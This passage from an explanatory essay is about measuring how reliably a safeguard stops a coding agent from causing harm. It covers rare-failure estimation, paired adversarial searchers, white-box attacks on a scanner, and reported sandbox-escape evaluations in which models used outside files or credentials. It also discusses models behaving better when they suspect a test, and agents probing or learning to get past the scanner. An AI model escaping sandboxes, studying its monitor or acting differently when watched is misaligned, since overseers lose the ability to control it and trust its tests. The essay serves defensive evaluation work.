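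Wu and Hilton's measure gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so before scoring the methods they adjusted the outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who is trying to find the true probability can't do that. Parulekar and Liu's newer scoring rule avoids this problem because it stays finite at zero. The user can also set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

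Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it beat multilevel splitting when the rule penalized underestimates much more. The second comparison matters more for a guarantee, because underestimating the base rate tenfold makes the resulting limit on failures ten times too low.

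None of this yet lets the company establish a base rate of 3 in 100 billion. That rate is nearly forty times lower than the lowest probability in either study. Both studies also looked at a single token chosen by a small model, whereas a harmful program contains hundreds of tokens and does its damage only when it runs. Even the values treated as true are uncertain at the bottom of the range. For a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce about four hits, so the standard error is about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

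They also cite work closer to the coding agent's situation. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt by steering its activations towards unsafe answers and reweighting the results. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to forecast from a small test how risk will grow in a large deployment. With any of these methods, an estimate above the target is a good reason to reject the safeguard, but an estimate below it is much weaker evidence that the safeguard is adequate.

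### Two searchers with different rewards

A base rate doesn't show how much the safeguard depends on the agent's aims, but the developer can measure this with a paired test. The test runs two searchers built on the same model, with the same tasks, access and number of drafts. One is rewarded for its task score and the other for causing the failure without being stopped by the scanner. Deletions are again too rare to count, so the developer can use any change outside the project folder as a proxy.

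Suppose that over 10,000 tasks, the task-rewarded searcher causes 30 such changes and the failure-rewarded searcher causes 4,000. The safeguard can't support a worst-case guarantee at this budget. It works fairly well against the first searcher mainly because that searcher isn't trying to get past it, so the safety argument needs good evidence about the agent's objective.

If both searchers cause thousands of changes, the agent's lack of malice provides little protection, and the developer should repair the safeguard before debating adversary models. If both cause almost none, the developer may be able to achieve a stronger guarantee, though the result covers only the attacks that the second searcher tried.

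If the failure-rewarded searcher causes fewer failures than the other searcher, it is a poor attacker, perhaps because the model's training makes it refuse to attack. The test then gives no information about the worst case.

The two searchers must have the same access, or the gap between their results will reflect what they know as well as what they are rewarded for. The developer can repeat the test with both searchers able to read the scanner's code. If the searcher rewarded for failures succeeds only when it can read the code, the safeguard depends on keeping the code secret, and the guarantee must include protecting it.

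The test also has to reproduce what the agent believes about how it is scored. If a searcher rewarded for the task had known OpenAI's real scoring rule, it would have had no reason to do what the agents did in July, so the test would have missed that behavior.

The gap disappears when success at the task requires the other side to fail. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) note in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* that researchers who trained agents for competitive games had to rotate the opponents, because agents rewarded only for winning learned to exploit a particular opponent. A scanner that the coding agent must get past to earn any high score is in a similar position to that opponent.

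### White-box testing as a defender's advantage

Developers can usually inspect their own safeguards more closely than an attacker can, which Casper and colleagues argue gives defenders an advantage. The researchers trained attackers to beat 20 fixed agents at a simulated football game. The black-box attacker saw only the game, while the white-box attackers also saw some of the target's internal state, such as its activations or its estimate of how well it was doing. The best white-box attackers scored as well after 5 million steps of play as the black-box attacker did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger.

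White-box attackers also did better in a second experiment, in which attackers tried to make GPT-2, a small language model, produce toxic text. The white-box attackers could alter the model's activations directly. A coding agent can't do that to its scanner, so some failures found this way may be impossible to trigger with any program the agent could write. A developer should try to reproduce such a failure with a real program before putting much effort into fixing it.

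With this advantage, the company can run a short white-box search of its own scanner and find some weaknesses that the agent would otherwise find over months of rejected drafts. The tenfold saving comes from one game and may be quite different for a scanner. A test that finds nothing is still not a guarantee, and the company loses the advantage if the agent can read the same files as the tester.

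### What the Mythos 5.2 tests measured

Anthropic has run something close to the first half of a paired test on its models. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

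Later in November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described Anthropic's evaluation for this behavior. Siren gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something outside that would help the model finish. It covers 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The tasks may stress urgency or call for a thorough search, but they never ask or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one.

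The results depend on what counts as failure. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without a reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The newer models therefore still often fail a guarantee that the agent stays in its sandbox, but they have improved greatly on a guarantee against misusing outside resources.

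Describing the sandbox and its rules to the model also reduced attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%. When Anthropic combined this with a tool for reporting flaws and a check on each action before it ran, unjustified use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Even if each model ran all 1,700 scenarios independently, zero failures would rule out only rates above about 0.18%. At 100,000 equally tempting tasks a day, that rate would mean about 180 failures a day. Ordinary tasks are far less tempting, and Anthropic cautions against reading the results as probabilities for real use.

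Siren doesn't include a searcher that is rewarded for escaping, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain if the model's aims changed. It also can't establish how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the UK institute's own testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

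In the worst case, such awareness could hide almost all of the model's failures. Suppose the same 96% applied to the sandbox test, and the model never used outside files when it suspected a test. All the failures would then come from the remaining 4% of scenarios, so an overall failure rate of 3.1% would mean the model failed in about 78% of those. This is very unlikely, because the two figures come from different tests and a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on it. But the 3.1% figure alone can't rule it out.

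Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. In an audit that used tools for reading the model's internal state, a judge found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a developer needs to know how much worse the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, and the 43% figure doesn't measure that.

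Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model may have recognized the test. To address this problem, Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to every situation the model could meet in use, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on it. The definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model could do by accident, and nobody has shown that the estimates work at that scale.

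### Signs that call for a stronger model

A company that starts with a weaker adversary model should decide in advance what would make it change. For the coding agent, these observations would justify a stronger one:

- Failures become more common as the agent writes more drafts. An average-case rate for single drafts no longer applies, and the company needs at least a bounded-search guarantee.
- The scanner rejects fewer programs over time, but a separate audit finds as many harmful ones as before. The agent is probably learning from the verdicts, which calls for the black-box adaptive model.
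- The same unusual workaround appears in unrelated tasks. The copies may be sharing results, so the search budget should cover all of them until the company has ruled this out.
- The agent opens the scanner's files, looks for its credentials or builds a copy to practise on. The company should assume white-box access.
- In repeated paired tests, the task-rewarded searcher causes nearly as many failures as the failure-rewarded one. The agent's objective no longer offers much protection.
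- The agent behaves better in runs that resemble tests. The company should stop counting clean tests as evidence for an average-case rate or for a claim about the agent's aims.

Most of these signs can appear before any harm does. If deletions rose from one a year to two, the company would need many years of records to be confident that the rate had changed, but a single attempt to open the scanner's files would show up in that day's log.
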